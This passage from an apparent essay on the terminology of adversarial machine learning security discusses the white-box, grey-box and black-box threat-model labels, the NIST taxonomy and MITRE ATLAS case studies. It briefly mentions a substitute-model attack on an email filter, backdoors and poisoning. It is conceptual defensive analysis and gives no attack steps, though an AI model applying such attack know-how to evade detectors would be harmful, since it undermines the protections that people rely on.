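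- **Model:** zero knowledge of its architecture and parameters.
- **Output:** the attacker sees only whether the detector blocked a file, without a score.

This takes longer to write than "black-box", but it settles most of the disagreements in the table of definitions. "Limited" on its own would be as vague as "grey-box", so researchers need to name the components and spell out the limits. One of the paper's reviewers asked whether attackers with different amounts of general expertise need different threat models, as in the phishing contest, where some teams knew HTML better than others. Apruzzese and colleagues thought not, and they advise researchers to state what the attacker knows about the target and to assume that the attacker is an expert in the technology.

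The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues describes attackers' access more clearly than it defines the labels white-box, grey-box and black-box. It separates control of the training data, model, source code and inputs from the ability to send queries, and records whether the attacker can choose training labels. But the meaning of "white-box" changes within the document. The general definition includes knowledge of the training data, while the section on evasion mentions only the model's architecture and parameters. An attacker who knows the model but not its training data is therefore white-box in the evasion section and grey-box under the general definitions. The glossary doesn't define white-box, black-box, threat model, evasion or robustness, and the document uses "AI system", "AI technology" and "AI applications" interchangeably.

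Vassilev and colleagues explain some differences between the fields. In ordinary security, stealing secret information violates confidentiality, but machine learning researchers tend to call it a privacy attack, even when the attacker steals a model's weights and learns nothing about any person. The taxonomy, which is voluntary NIST guidance, deliberately excludes attacks that resemble traditional cybersecurity, so a company that wants to protect a whole product needs a second taxonomy for the rest.

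ATLAS gives security teams specific cases to study, including the attack on Cylance's malware detector and one on Proofpoint's email protection. In the Proofpoint case, researchers trained a substitute model and used what they learned from it against the real product. Vassilev and colleagues stress that both attacks were demonstrations and did not lead to attacks by criminals. Counting catalogue entries as evidence of crime would be a mistake, as would counting every puzzling phishing page as a gradient attack. Appel considers both the NIST and MITRE frameworks practical, but notes that they require training that many practitioners lack.

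Reporting schemes depend on vocabulary too. A journalist writing about a man who beat a face recognition check with wigs, as happened in a $2.5 million benefits fraud, would more likely write "fraud" or "disguise" than "evasion". The 2022 search of the AI Incident Database for "evasion" could therefore have missed any such cases. Vulnerability reports work well for a flaw such as EchoLeak, which one company could fix in one product, but less well for image classifiers' general weakness to small changes in their input, which no single company can fix.

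Another approach is to ask system owners questions that don't require the vocabulary. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) uses a questionnaire about matters such as how easily a particular attacker could alter the model's inputs. A language model rewrites the questions to fit the owner's product, and the software ranks the possible attacks by risk. This could have helped the interview participants who knew their systems well but confused the names of attacks. However, the rankings rely partly on success rates from published papers, which can mean different things. Shapira and colleagues report that the results agreed closely with experts' views on six applications.

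Appel proposes adding a security section to model cards, the short documents that describe a model's purpose and limits. But developers often don't fill in the existing sections. In a 2022 study, fewer than half of the models had a card, and fewer than 20% of the cards covered risks and limitations.

### The case for separate vocabularies

Machine learning researchers have good reasons to keep using some terms in their own way. They distinguish poisoning from evasion because the two require different defences. Checking the training data can remove a backdoor but won't stop someone from altering an image later, and adversarial training against small pixel changes isn't designed to find a backdoor. If "evasion" referred only to the attacker's goal, researchers would need another short name for attacks on a trained model.

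"Adversarial" is useful for a similar reason. Models also fail because of rain, unusual accents or old data, so machine learning researchers need a word for failures that somebody caused on purpose. In a security department, the word adds nothing to "attack", which already implies intent.

Changing established terms would also make older work harder to read. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject posted online between 2021 and July 2024, and chose terms consistent with that literature. Bieringer and colleagues leave open whether companies should treat attacks on machine learning separately from other security threats.

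These arguments support specialist terms that researchers use consistently among themselves and explain to everyone else, but they give little support to "white-box", whose meaning varies even among papers on the same kind of attack.
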